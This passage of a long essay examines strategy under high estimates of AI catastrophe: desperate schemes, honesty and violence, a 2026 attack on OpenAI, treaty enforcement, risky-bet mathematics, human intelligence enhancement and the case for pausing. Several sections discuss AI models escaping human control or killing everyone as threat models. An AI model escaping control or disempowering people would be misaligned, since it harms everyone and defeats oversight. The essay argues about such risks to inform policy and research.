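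Another objection is that the scheme's chance of working is usually much lower than it looks. Yudkowsky guesses that a plan that seemed certain to succeed even to him might have a 50% chance in practice, and that one that seems to have a 40% chance has none. He gives no evidence for these figures, and the second would rule out almost every plan proposed. But there is a good reason to lower such estimates, because someone who picks the most promising of many uncertain plans will tend to pick one whose chances they have overestimated.

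Finally, desperate schemes often do harm. They take money and people away from work that would help in more likely circumstances, and some would make matters worse if they failed. Their inventors are also unlikely to notice this, because anyone who answers each criticism with "if that's true, we're all dead anyway" has stopped checking the plan for faults.

### Weighting without believing

The argument is right that people should give more weight to situations in which their work could make a difference, as in the earlier example of a nearly hopeless world and one with even odds. But it is a mistake to conclude that something is true because your work would matter most if it were.

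Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence is more than ten years away. An eight-year project would have a 1% chance of solving alignment if there is that much time, and no chance otherwise. A two-year project would have a 0.1% chance either way. The long project is the better choice even though the researcher expects it to come too late, because its overall chance of success is 20% of 1%, or 0.2%.

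If news like the forecasts of November 2026 then lowers the chance of having ten years to 5%, the long project is worth 0.05%, half as much as the short one, and the researcher should switch. Someone who had decided to assume ten years would keep comparing 1% with 0.1% and never switch.

The real probability matters for the researcher's other decisions too. A researcher who adopts an assumption only to choose a project would be wrong to use it as grounds for telling a funder that there is plenty of time or for opposing a pause as unnecessary.

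### Playing to your outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that the right aim is to maximise its log odds of survival. He agreed with Yudkowsky's strategy but thought "dying with dignity" was the wrong slogan for it. When he searched for the phrase online, the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives. It made him think of someone peaceful and resigned, which he found depressing.

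Ladish preferred to think of a Magic player who is losing but still looking for a way to win. Wizards of the Coast gives a famous example from the professional tour. Craig Jones was far behind against Olivier Ruel when he drew Char, a card that deals damage. The obvious move was to use it on Ruel's best creature, but that would only have delayed Jones's loss by a few turns. He used it on Ruel instead, which would win him the game only if his next card could deal the remaining damage. He drew Lightning Helix, which dealt exactly the three points he needed.

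Ladish writes that a Magic player facing long odds knows they will probably lose, but keeps playing and looking for outs until the game ends. He thinks people can be just as realistic about humanity's odds without giving up hope. He finds it motivating to think about a wonderful future, and says he has stopped letting his mood depend on the probabilities.

He knew his slogan could encourage the mistake Yudkowsky had described, so he says people must identify a real out before they play to it. People who haven't found one should look for one rather than settle for the nearest thing and pretend it will work. He suggests searching for new alignment methods, recruiting exceptional researchers, or finding policies that would slow the race between companies.

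Ladish distinguishes a real out from what he calls a comfortable improbability by asking whether it has to go right for humanity to survive. Any successful plan will probably need several unlikely things to happen, and he thinks it is reasonable to work on one of them while doubting that the rest will happen. Suppose that survival requires both a halt to AI development and a better method of alignment. Someone can work on the method without believing that a halt is coming. But someone who says "my method will work because companies will surely adopt it" is relying on a comfortable assumption that doesn't make adoption more likely.

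This test is useful but hard to apply, because nobody knows everything that survival requires. People who think their own project is essential may only have failed to imagine the alternatives.

### Do the slogans help?

A commenter called AI_WAIFU began a reply to Yudkowsky's post with an obscenity and argued that, whatever the odds, aiming for dignity was emotionally equivalent to giving up. AI_WAIFU did not expect to fight as hard for dignity as for a future worth having, and would be ashamed, if the world survived, to remember having had such a modest goal. Others asked why Yudkowsky couldn't have replaced "dignity" with "heroism" and kept everything else.

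Yudkowsky's definition rules out giving up, but people can still object to how the words make them feel. Ladish reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after repeatedly hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. Other readers were relieved to stop pretending that things would work out. The MIRI colleague who had explained the joke thought that people could lose touch with reality if they refused to contemplate defeat, or lose their drive if they expected it. He recommended trying both attitudes and keeping whichever helped with work. These anecdotes seem to be the best evidence anyone has about how the phrase affects people.

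The doubts about "outs" are more serious, because they concern plans as well as moods. Magic players know which cards are in their decks, but people facing AI risk do not know all the ways they might survive. If they play only to the ways they can think of, they may destroy their chances of surviving in some other way. One reader pointed out that a player's best hope may be that the next few turns go less badly than expected, and then it is better to play normally. The strategy guide also advises losing players to complicate the game in the hope of something unexpected, which is reasonable when only the game is at stake but dangerous for someone whose experiments could kill other people.

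A hundred people who each play to a different out may also get in one another's way, and a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to find than one that solves alignment. A slogan that inspires many people to do useful work could still do more harm than good if it persuades a few that a reckless plan is their only hope. Ladish accepted that this was a legitimate concern, but he thought it a bigger problem that too few people were trying to come up with good plans. He admitted that he did not yet know of any outs himself.

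### Lying and panic

Neither man thinks that desperate odds excuse people from ordinary morality. Yudkowsky imagines someone proposing to tell the public that everything is fine, so that people stay calm and donors keep giving until hope appears. He replies that the lie would ruin that hope when it came, because a breakthrough that needed thousands of people to act together would fail if the public had spent years hearing there was no problem. If good people lie whenever they think it useful, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can't even coordinate with one another.

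He objects to public panic for a similar reason. If the people who warn about AI can't control themselves, others will associate the warning with their behaviour and take it less seriously. He recommends having any breakdown in private or with a friend. But he does not want people to keep quiet about the danger. He tried for a while to avoid alarming anyone, and it achieved nothing.

These are arguments from expected value, and they depend on people noticing the less obvious downsides of their actions. Yudkowsky gives the example of robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. Some people who consider the consequences immediately think of the chance of getting caught, the harm to trust, and what would happen if everyone did it, while others count only the benefit to the poor. He advises the second group to stop calculating expected value and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

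### Could enough be at stake to override the rules?

One commenter rejected all this, arguing that dignity exists only in human minds, so it will be worth nothing if humans die out, and that results are what count in nature. The commenter concluded that people should break moral rules if doing so would raise the chance of survival by even 1 in 100,000.

Yudkowsky asked how likely such a plan was to work, and the commenter admitted to being a poor judge of probabilities below 1%. This matters because very small gains are easy to cancel out. Suppose honest efforts have a 1% chance of saving the world, and the exposure of a rule-breaking plan would ruin them. Even a one-in-1,000 risk of exposure would then lower the chance of saving the world by one in 100,000, which is as much as the plan was supposed to add. A secret scheme that harms people is much more likely than that to be exposed.

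Yudkowsky adds that people who expect to fail have an especially weak excuse for wrongdoing. Breaking a moral rule might be debatable if it would really save the world. But someone who breaks one for a plan that almost certainly won't work will probably have done something terrible, with everyone dying anyway.

This leaves open what to do if a terrible act would work. Threshold deontology is the view that moral rules hold until enough is at stake. Human extinction would surely be enough, so on that view the objection to a desperate act depends on whether it would succeed. Someone who thinks some acts are wrong whatever the results can reject the act even if it would work, but has to accept that people should sometimes let everyone die.

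The same question came up in 2026, when Yudkowsky argued that terrorism would not stop AI and critics asked whether he thought it would be justified if it did. According to one reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he said no and referred them to an older essay of his, which argued that people are too good at persuading themselves that a harmful act serves the common good. On this view, the conclusion "I must do this terrible thing to save everyone" is a sign that a person's reasoning has gone wrong. Higher stakes don't weaken the argument, because they make self-deception more likely. Others who work on AI safety wanted a plainer answer and said that trying to murder someone over AI is wrong for the same reasons that murder usually is.

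### Private violence

In *Criminal Complaint* (2026), FBI agent Alexis Villalobos alleges that a man from Texas threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses in San Francisco before dawn on 10 April 2026, setting fire to a driveway gate. About an hour and a half later, he allegedly struck the glass doors of an AI company's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police found a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction" and encouraged others to commit similar crimes. According to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that they were the targets.

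The more serious of the two federal charges carries a sentence of five to 20 years, according to the Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). The accused also faces state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, and pleaded not guilty to them in May, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). In July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, ABC7 San Francisco reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). If the lawyer is right and the allegations are true, fear of AI only partly explains the attack.

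Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reported that PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, condemned the violence. It also reported that the suspect had been active on a PauseAI discussion forum two years earlier.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, responded that such attacks could not save anyone, even if the attackers gave up all their morals, because no single executive, researcher or company is essential to AI development. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would join other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, competitors would buy the chips that company could no longer use, because Nvidia, the main supplier, already has more customers than it can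 serve.

He contrasts this with campaigning against coal, where preventing the construction of one power station reduces the world's emissions a little. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He compares private violence to a parent killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not work however desperate the parent was.

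A reader objected that the comparison missed what an attacker probably believes, that executives are driving the race and removing one would gain time. Time is valuable, but an attack on one person would gain very little and would make it harder to win public support for laws that could gain years. Yudkowsky pointed out that some people who want faster AI development had been taunting their opponents for not resorting to violence. He argued that they would hardly do this if they thought violence would slow AI down.

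He also claimed that non-violent movements succeed more often, at least in countries with functioning police. In the discussion of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a reader who had reviewed the research was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but only 40% confident that violent protests backfire. One of the reader's sources, a 2021 analysis by Orazani and colleagues, combined experiments in which participants read news articles about protests. Articles about peaceful protests made participants more favourable to the cause by a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Articles about violent protests made them very slightly less favourable, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

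Another reader objected that such experiments can't measure intimidation, that researchers are reluctant to publish evidence in favour of violence, and that the American revolutionaries won. These points weaken the claim that violence never works, but revolutionaries who overthrow a government are in a different position from someone who attacks an executive. Intimidating one company also would not intimidate its competitors in other countries.

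In 2022, Yudkowsky considered whether talking plainly about doom might drive some people to desperate acts, and he decided to speak anyway. He took the same view after the attack. He thinks the movement's leaders have a duty to ask their supporters to be peaceful, but that society can't let the possible reactions of disturbed people determine what anyone may say about a danger to everyone.

### Force under a treaty

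Yudkowsky does support one use of force. In his 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, he proposed an international ban on training the most powerful AI systems and said that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Some critics called this incitement to violence. Liron Shapira defended the idea in a 2026 debate, arguing that every enforceable rule relies on force as a last resort and that nobody would suffer violence unless they broke the treaty.

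In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky distinguishes state force from private violence by whether people can predict and avoid it. Taxes ultimately depend on armed police, but people can learn the rules, pay what they owe and never meet the police. They have no such protection against strangers who decide for themselves whom to attack. State enforcement could also work where private violence can't, because a treaty could apply everywhere at once. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Aaron Scher, 2025) describes a possible treaty of this kind, whose enforcement options include sanctions and destroying infrastructure.

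Yudkowsky says he spells out the threat in advance because wars often begin when one side fails to understand what the other will do. His hardest case is North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear weapons. If it built a secret data centre and ignored every warning, he would have other countries destroy the building with conventional missiles. He doubts North Korea would answer with nuclear weapons, but he would accept the risk. He rules out nuclear strikes on data centres. A reader reminded him that he had once imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons to enforce a ban. He had already retracted that remark and apologised for it.

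An attack can be predictable and still be unlawful. A reader of the TIME article knew of no treaty that allowed its members to attack a country that had neither signed it nor attacked anyone. The reader added that Israel's bombing of the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq was not a precedent, because it broke international law, even if it was the right decision. A country that refused to sign an AI treaty could foresee an airstrike and avoid it by closing its data centre, but it would never have agreed to the rule. The United Nations Security Council could make such a strike lawful by authorising it as a response to a threat to peace. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so the Council could not enforce a ban against any of them without that country's consent.

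## Risky bets when the safe course will probably fail

Most risky bets are peaceful and honest. A funder who expects ordinary work to fail could back an unproven theory of alignment, or a decades-long attempt to produce better researchers, instead of work to improve the methods AI companies already use. Either bet would probably achieve nothing. The usual argument for making it anyway is an analogy with sport.

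### Why a losing team should gamble

Suppose an American football team needs 50 yards and has four plays left. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (Skinner, 2011) compares three plays with invented success rates. A run gains 3 yards 90% of the time, a short pass gains 10 yards 25% of the time, and a long "Hail Mary" pass gains 50 yards 2% of the time. The run is the best play on average, at 2.7 yards, and the Hail Mary is the worst, at 1 yard. But four runs gain at most 12 yards, and four short passes at most 40. Four Hail Marys give the team a 7.8% chance of getting the 50 yards it needs, so it should throw them, since losing by more is no worse.

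A team that is ahead should play cautiously. According to *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015), a favourite can improve its chance of winning this way, even if it scores fewer points on average.

The amount of time left matters too. If a game has four times as many plays, choosing plays with a higher average score gains four times as many points, but the spread of possible scores only doubles. Skinner concludes that a team with a long game ahead should mostly choose the plays with the best average, and that gambling makes most sense near the end.

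Ice hockey coaches seem to gamble too late when their team is losing. They can replace the goalkeeper with an extra attacker, which nearly quadruples the opponent's chance of scoring and less than doubles their own team's. Clifford Asness and Aaron Brown calculated that a team should do this with 5 minutes 40 seconds left if it is one goal behind, and with 11 minutes 40 seconds left if it is two behind. Coaches usually wait until about the last minute. Chicago Booth's *Why We Avoid 'Sudden Death' Situations* reports Asness and Brown's explanation that coaches are protecting their reputations. A coach who gambles early looks lucky if the team wins and may be fired if it loses badly. Research funders may have a similar motive, since a failed conventional project is easier to defend than a failed strange one.

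### The threshold model

Suppose, as before, that a project succeeds only if its result exceeds a threshold T, but that the result follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The chance of success is then 1 − Φ((T − m)/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. This chance depends only on how many standard deviations the threshold is above or below the mean.

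| Plan | Chance of success if T = 3 | Chance of success if T = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe course (m = 0, s = 1) | 0.13% | 84% |
| More spread (m = 0, s = 1.5) | 2.3% | 75% |
| More spread, lower mean (m = −1.5, s = 1.5) | 0.13% | 37% |

If outcomes are normally distributed and success requires a result three standard deviations above the mean, a riskier plan with 50% more spread makes success about 17 times as likely. That gain disappears if the plan also lowers the mean by 1.5 of the original standard deviations. When the mean is already above the threshold for success, extra spread makes failure more likely.

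In general, increasing the spread by 50% is worthwhile as long as the mean falls by less than half its distance from the threshold. That limit is 1.5 units for a side that is 3 units short and 0.5 units for a side that is 1 unit short.

The size of the gain depends on how likely extreme results are, which nobody knows for alignment research. If results followed a logistic distribution with the same standard deviations, the chance would rise from 0.43% to 2.6%, a sixfold gain.

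### Does the argument apply to AI?

The model treats all failures as equally bad, but people might survive some of them. In the earlier probability tree, suppose a company rushed to build a more capable AI, hoping it would solve alignment. If this raised the chance of success from 10% to 12% but cut the chance of surviving a failure from 58% to 50%, the overall chance of survival would fall from 62% to 56%.

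Some outcomes could also be worse than extinction. Raising the spread from 1 to 1.5 would increase the chance of a result below −3 by as much as the chance of a result above 3. If the low result would be as bad as the high one would be good, the gamble would have no expected benefit.

The case for risky bets also requires near misses to be worthless, as in the football example. If every improvement in the result were worth the same amount, only the average result would matter. Yudkowsky thinks near misses in alignment are nearly worthless, because an almost-aligned superintelligence would still kill everyone. Kokotajlo expects people to lose control but not necessarily to die, so he has more reason to value partial progress.

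Coaches can estimate averages and spreads from thousands of games, but nobody has such a record for attempts to align a superintelligence. A strange plan may simply be a bad one, with a low average and no more spread than the safe course. Yudkowsky warns that desperate schemes look better to their inventors than they are, which is a reason to suspect this.

A gamble can also damage other people's attempts. Suppose ten teams each have an independent 2% chance of solving alignment, which gives an 18% chance that at least one will. One team finds a gamble that would double its own chance to 4% but cut each of the other teams' chances by a quarter, perhaps by speeding up the race between companies or causing a scandal that makes governments distrust the whole field. Although the gamble would improve that team's chance, the overall chance would fall to 16%.

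Finally, a gamble helps only if the safe course really is likely to fail. Suppose someone isn't sure whether the threshold is 3 or −1. Extra spread raises the chance of success by about 2 percentage points if the threshold is 3 and lowers it by about 9 if it is −1, so the gamble is worthwhile only if they are more than 81% confident that they are far behind. If the gamble also lowers the mean by half a unit, they need to be 96% confident. Yudkowsky might be that confident, but Christiano and Hubinger are not.

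### Many long shots instead of one

Making a project riskier is different from backing a wider variety of projects. Backing ten unrelated projects can raise the chance that at least one works, even if none of them is reckless.

Splitting money among several risky projects works best when each project has diminishing returns. Suppose a project has a 3% chance of success with $1 million and a 10% chance with $10 million. A funder with $10 million could give it all to one project and have a 10% chance of success, or give $1 million each to ten independent projects and have a 26% chance that at least one succeeds.

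The advantage shrinks if the projects depend on the same assumption. Suppose all ten can succeed only if superintelligence is at least 20 years away, which has a 20% chance of being true, and each then has a 15% chance of success. Each project still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 16%. The advantage can disappear if small projects are useless, for example because the research needs an expensive laboratory.

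People must also be able to tell which project has succeeded. If ten teams produce ten theories of alignment and nobody can test them safely, choosing one at random gives the same 3% chance of success as funding a single team. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks alignment has to work on the first critical try.

Even so, people who choose projects separately will probably spread their efforts too little. If everyone correctly judges that one area is the most important and works on it, nobody may be left to work on the second most important. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2026), in *FAQ: isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, makes this complaint about efforts to reduce AI risk. He asks whether a newcomer would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation, or the third on speeding up human intelligence enhancement, which is his own field. Being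 third is an advantage only if the field can help at all, but his point about how people choose is good.

### A mathematical theory of agents

AI companies mostly build a more capable model, look for ways to correct its behaviour, test it and then start on the next one. Some theorists want instead to stop as much capabilities work as possible and first develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, until it justifies high confidence in an alignment method. They would then test the method in experiments designed to do little harm if the theory were wrong, and fix any problems before trying anything more ambitious. They would also try to delay results that could help someone build a dangerous system until the end.

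A good theory is attractive because it could apply to systems nobody has built yet. Experiments on today's models can't directly show how a much more capable one will behave, but a theory might let us predict it, just as physics lets engineers calculate whether a new bridge will stand before anyone drives across it.

MIRI spent years on the theory of idealised agents. Some critics doubt that the right theory exists, or that developers could learn much from it about the enormous trained networks they build. Benson-Tilsen, who regrets the years he spent on alignment, compares the task to asking the ancient Greeks to reach the moon in 15 years, and thinks alignment may be harder.

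Nobody has a reliable estimate of how long the theory would take, and its supporters admit they have a long way to go. Meanwhile, Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. AI systems that are good at mathematics could also speed up work on the theory. But a computer can only check the proof, and people would still have to decide whether its definitions capture what they mean by an aligned system. If the definitions are wrong, a correct proof could convince people that a dangerous system is safe.

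Theoretical research is cheap to fund, could succeed where the companies' methods fail, and does little harm if it comes to nothing. Some results might help people build more powerful AI, though usually only after further work. It therefore makes sense to fund some theorists as a gamble, even if each has only a small chance of success, but not to count on them.

### Producing smarter researchers

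Yudkowsky and Soares now prefer a different long shot, making people intelligent enough to solve alignment. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that alignment is solvable in principle but that today's researchers can't reliably tell whether they have solved it. Alchemists were likewise often sure they had found the secret of making gold, and nothing in their own thinking warned them that they hadn't. Einstein, on the other hand, worked out general relativity from very little evidence. People one or two steps beyond him might notice when they were fooling themselves, and might expect an idea to work only when it would.

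Enhanced people would also start with human emotions and motives, so nobody would have to align an alien mind first. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a group of enhanced people might try to seize power. They think this risk would be manageable if enhancement were gradual, institutions were well designed and the people chosen were visibly kind.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen says he thinks the most promising method is to create embryos with many of the genetic variants associated with high intelligence. Scientists can already combine thousands of variants into a score that explains over 12% of the variation in IQ. He calculates that strong selection on such a score could add about 50 IQ points, or 3.3 standard deviations. Researchers would create such embryos by editing stem cells or by repeatedly selecting among cells or chromosomes.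 The main obstacle is that a cell also carries chemical marks that control which genes are active, and nobody yet knows how to set them all correctly for a healthy embryo.

These figures are very uncertain. Geneticists measure the effects of variants in ordinary people, who have a mix of helpful and unhelpful ones, and the effects may not add up in someone with an extreme combination. Benson-Tilsen wants many people who are seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a trillion reaches. The gain he calculates is less than half of those seven standard deviations, so the rest would have to come from exceptional parents or stronger selection.

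Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but the obstacles are larger. Gene editors are hard to deliver to the brain and can damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes act in childhood. Brain implants currently provide fewer than 10,000 connections, but a major improvement might need more than a million, and the electrodes kill more neurons than they record. A computer emulation of a human brain could in principle run faster than the original, but a partial success might be a dangerous advance in AI.

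Benson-Tilsen also doubts that adult methods would be quicker to develop. Each experiment could take months or years, and researchers have no equivalent of the genetic data from people already alive. He would probably join an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but expects smaller efforts to take decades. If he is right, one large project would be better here than ten small ones.

### Can enhancement arrive in time?

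One optimistic estimate in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) ("HIA" is human intelligence amplification) was that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible in 5 to 10 years. A critic of *New cause area human intelligence amplification* points out that a child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. On these figures, the first enhanced researchers would start work between about 2051 and 2061. Another reader's self-described wild guess was 50 years, because doctors would probably want to see one slightly modified generation grow up before attempting larger changes.

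On current forecasts, enhancing human researchers would come far too late. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that even the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. *If Anyone Builds It* states that enhancement is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032 and can't win a race against AI companies. The companies would have to stop first, and the enhanced researchers might then need years or decades.

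Benson-Tilsen agrees that genetic enhancement is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but thinks people are too sure that it will. In his view, current models mostly reproduce skills that people have already demonstrated, and AI is speeding up coding more than the kind of thinking that matters most. The November forecasts weaken this argument but do not refute it.

He also argues that enhancement is worth speeding up even if AGI will probably come first. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and enhancement would save the world once it was ready. Extra work that made it ready in 40 years instead of 50 would prevent catastrophe if AGI would have arrived during those ten years. The chance of this is 0.95^40 − 0.95^50, or about 5%. If the annual chance of AGI is 10%, that chance is still about 1%.

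But at 20% a year, it drops to about 0.01%, and forecasts for the next few years put the annual risk even higher. The gain depends almost entirely on whether something interrupts AI development. Suppose there is an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives before enhancement can help, and a 20% chance that a halt or a technical obstacle reduces the annual risk to 2%. The ten years are then worth about 1.6 percentage points. If enhancement has a one in ten chance of saving the world, they are worth 0.16 points, which is still a lot for one field to contribute. In deciding whether to fund enhancement, the chance of a very long delay therefore matters more than the most likely date for superintelligence.

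Lack of time is an awkward reason to gamble on theory or enhancement, because both are long shots that need more time than the ordinary work they are supposed to replace.

### Would smarter people make things safer?

Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* sets out this case against Benson-Tilsen's own field. Research into new kinds of AI depends heavily on difficult ideas, so having more brilliant people would speed it up a great deal. Regulation depends more on public opinion and political will, so greater intelligence may help it less. Many gifted people would also go where the money and status are, as they do now.

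One reader pointed out that millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on AI risk, and concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic good sense. Benson-Tilsen replied that wisdom and similar qualities are rare at every level of intelligence, but people who have them can achieve more if they are also clever. He hopes widespread enhancement would produce some people with both.

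His general defence, in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), is a "reversal test". If making everyone less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then making people more intelligent probably would reduce it. The first premise is the weak one, because a population with fewer brilliant engineers might take much longer to build superintelligence, and pessimists who want a halt already believe that slower progress would make people safer. Enhancement looks better if a halt is already in force, because the new researchers would have fewer opportunities to build dangerous systems and more time to work on alignment.

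Efforts to enhance human minds have a poor practical record so far. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It* that appeals for funders and scientists, recommends articles by Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan. The two founded Bootstrap Bio, a company that wanted to edit human embryos. *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (Alexander and Swetlitz, 2025) reports that they had moved away from editing adults. Bootstrap Bio ceased operations in late 2025, and a competitor, Manhattan Genomics, has also closed. A report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society gives lack of money and internal conflict as the causes.

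Two other start-ups, Preventive and Origin Genomics, were still trying to create genetically modified babies in May 2026 (Piquard, 2026, *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*). Preventive says its purpose is to prevent disease. Increasing intelligence would require much the same techniques, but many countries ban them, and critics fear a return of eugenics.

A reader of *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* whose company works on gene editing still thought that alignment was most likely to be solved by smart people working on it now. The reader was pursuing enhancement as well because governments might one day agree to a pause, and it would be a shame if nobody had a plan for using the time.

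## The case for pausing to gain time

Mathematical theory and human enhancement would both take longer than current forecasts allow, and ordinary alignment research may too. The obvious remedy is to slow AI development down. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Making superintelligence safe takes time.
2. At the current pace, someone will build superintelligence before researchers have finished that work.
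3. Researchers could use extra time to raise the chance of success.
4. The delay would cost less than it gained.

Someone who expects alignment to fail on the current schedule already accepts the first two, but may still think that researchers would waste a pause or that a pause would do too much damage in other ways. A campaign for a pause may also fail.

### A break-even test

Let p be the chance of success without a pause and r the chance with one. An attempt to bring about a pause works with probability q. If it fails, it lowers the chance of success by c, perhaps because the campaigners neglected more useful work or made enemies. The attempt is worth making if

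q(r − p) > (1 − q)c.

Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of success at 5%, thinks a pause would raise it to 30%, and gives the campaign for a pause a one in ten chance of working. The expected gain is then 2.5 percentage points, so the attempt is worthwhile unless a failed campaign would lower the chance of success by more than about 2.8 points. That is over half of the original 5%, and an ordinary political campaign would have to go very badly to do so much harm. If a failed campaign would lower the chance by one point, a campaign with a 4% chance of working is still worthwhile.

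The same campaign is worth much less to an optimist. If a pause would raise the chance of success from 80% to 85%, a failed campaign that lowered it by 0.6 points would cancel the expected gain. But a pessimist who thinks a pause would only raise the chance from 5% to 6% has even less reason to campaign than the optimist.

The harm from a failed attempt to pause depends on who tries it and how. A careful AI company that stops by itself could lose its lead and achieve nothing. In *Against SURA* (short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defends a fallback plan in case nobody manages to stop the race. The companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their lead over the others lasted, use that time for alignment research with models close to superintelligence, and release a superintelligence just before a less careful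 rival could. Alexander would prefer a global pause lasting decades. But he objects to people who want careful companies to stop unilaterally now, because he thinks they would give up the fallback (a large c) for an "infinitesimal" improvement in the odds of a global pause (a tiny q).

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replies that a company could make its pause conditional. It would stop training more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and start training again if nobody followed its example. The company would then lose much less if the pause failed. Irving admits that it might be hard to persuade a company to do this, because it would have to decide whether to resume training based on ambiguous evidence of how its rivals were reacting, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

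### Building the brakes

One of the most thorough recent discussions of slowing down comes from Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself. He thinks safe development depends on three "security factors":

- Safety progress is the ability to build more capable AI safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be.
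- Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

Weakness in one factor makes the others more important. If safety progress is slow, people need more restraint. Even a perfectly accurate warning is useless to people who have no means of restraint.

Carlsmith argues most firmly for having the option to stop, which he calls "building the brakes". He thinks there are realistic scenarios in which AI will kill or disempower everyone unless development slows down a great deal. He says people who accept this but oppose any restraint are in effect planning to die in those scenarios.

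Someone can support building the ability to pause AI development without supporting a pause today. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that, in two years, it will learn that the next generation of models would probably escape human control. If it needs two years to pass laws, train inspectors and learn to track computer chips, it has to start now. There is an 80% chance that it won't need these preparations, but they cost much less than a pause. Preparing may also become harder with time. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI.

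Carlsmith also thinks people may be too gloomy about q, because they assume that countries racing to build AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, there is a 50% risk of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, a 60% risk if your rival does, and a 10% risk if both go slowly. If your rival is racing, you do better by racing too. But if your rival is holding back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and a better position if humanity survives may well not be worth that. Both countries could therefore hold back without either being tempted to cheat. This only works if both governments believe in the danger, and Carlsmith accepts that one of them may not.

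Even a successful pause might not last long. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow research on algorithms, but AI could speed that research up. Carlsmith therefore has more hope of a pause lasting a few years than one lasting decades. He thinks the first few years would be the most valuable, because researchers would solve the easiest problems first.

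### How restraint could do harm

Carlsmith's biggest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. A national regulator could approve AI models without building any, as regulators already do with aircraft, and companies could keep competing. Rival countries would have a much harder time finding a neutral regulator. International inspectors might need to know how a new American model worked before approving it, and the United States would assume that its secrets would soon reach China. Countries could avoid this problem by merging their AI projects, or a single country could enforce the rules through military superiority, but either arrangement would give a few people enormous power.

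Democracies might also lose ground to authoritarian states, for example by regulating their own companies while other countries race ahead. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a dictator who builds one first won't benefit from it, so someone confident that alignment won't be solved has less reason to worry about this risk. But a dictator might still gain a lasting advantage from weaker systems that people can control.

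A badly designed pause could cause a backlash without making anyone safer, and voters who thought it was pointless might refuse a second pause when they needed one. Unused computing power and better algorithms could also build up during the pause, creating what people call an overhang. If companies put all of it to use when the pause ended, AI could improve so suddenly that society had no time to adapt.

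In the break-even test, a backlash against a failed campaign is part of c, while an overhang reduces r. Concentrated power is harder to include because it can make success worth less. Solving alignment may still lead to a terrible outcome if a dictator controls the superintelligence. Anyone using the test therefore has to consider such harms separately.

Carlsmith still thinks restraint is worth serious effort, but he disagrees with those who would give up technical alignment research and campaign only for a ban. He thinks technical work could be decisive in many scenarios, with or without a pause.

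### How long must a pause be?

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, has built a mathematical model of this question. It covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Over that period, capability F rises from 0 to 1. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control, and its hazard rate is the chance per month that it happens, given that it hasn't happened yet:

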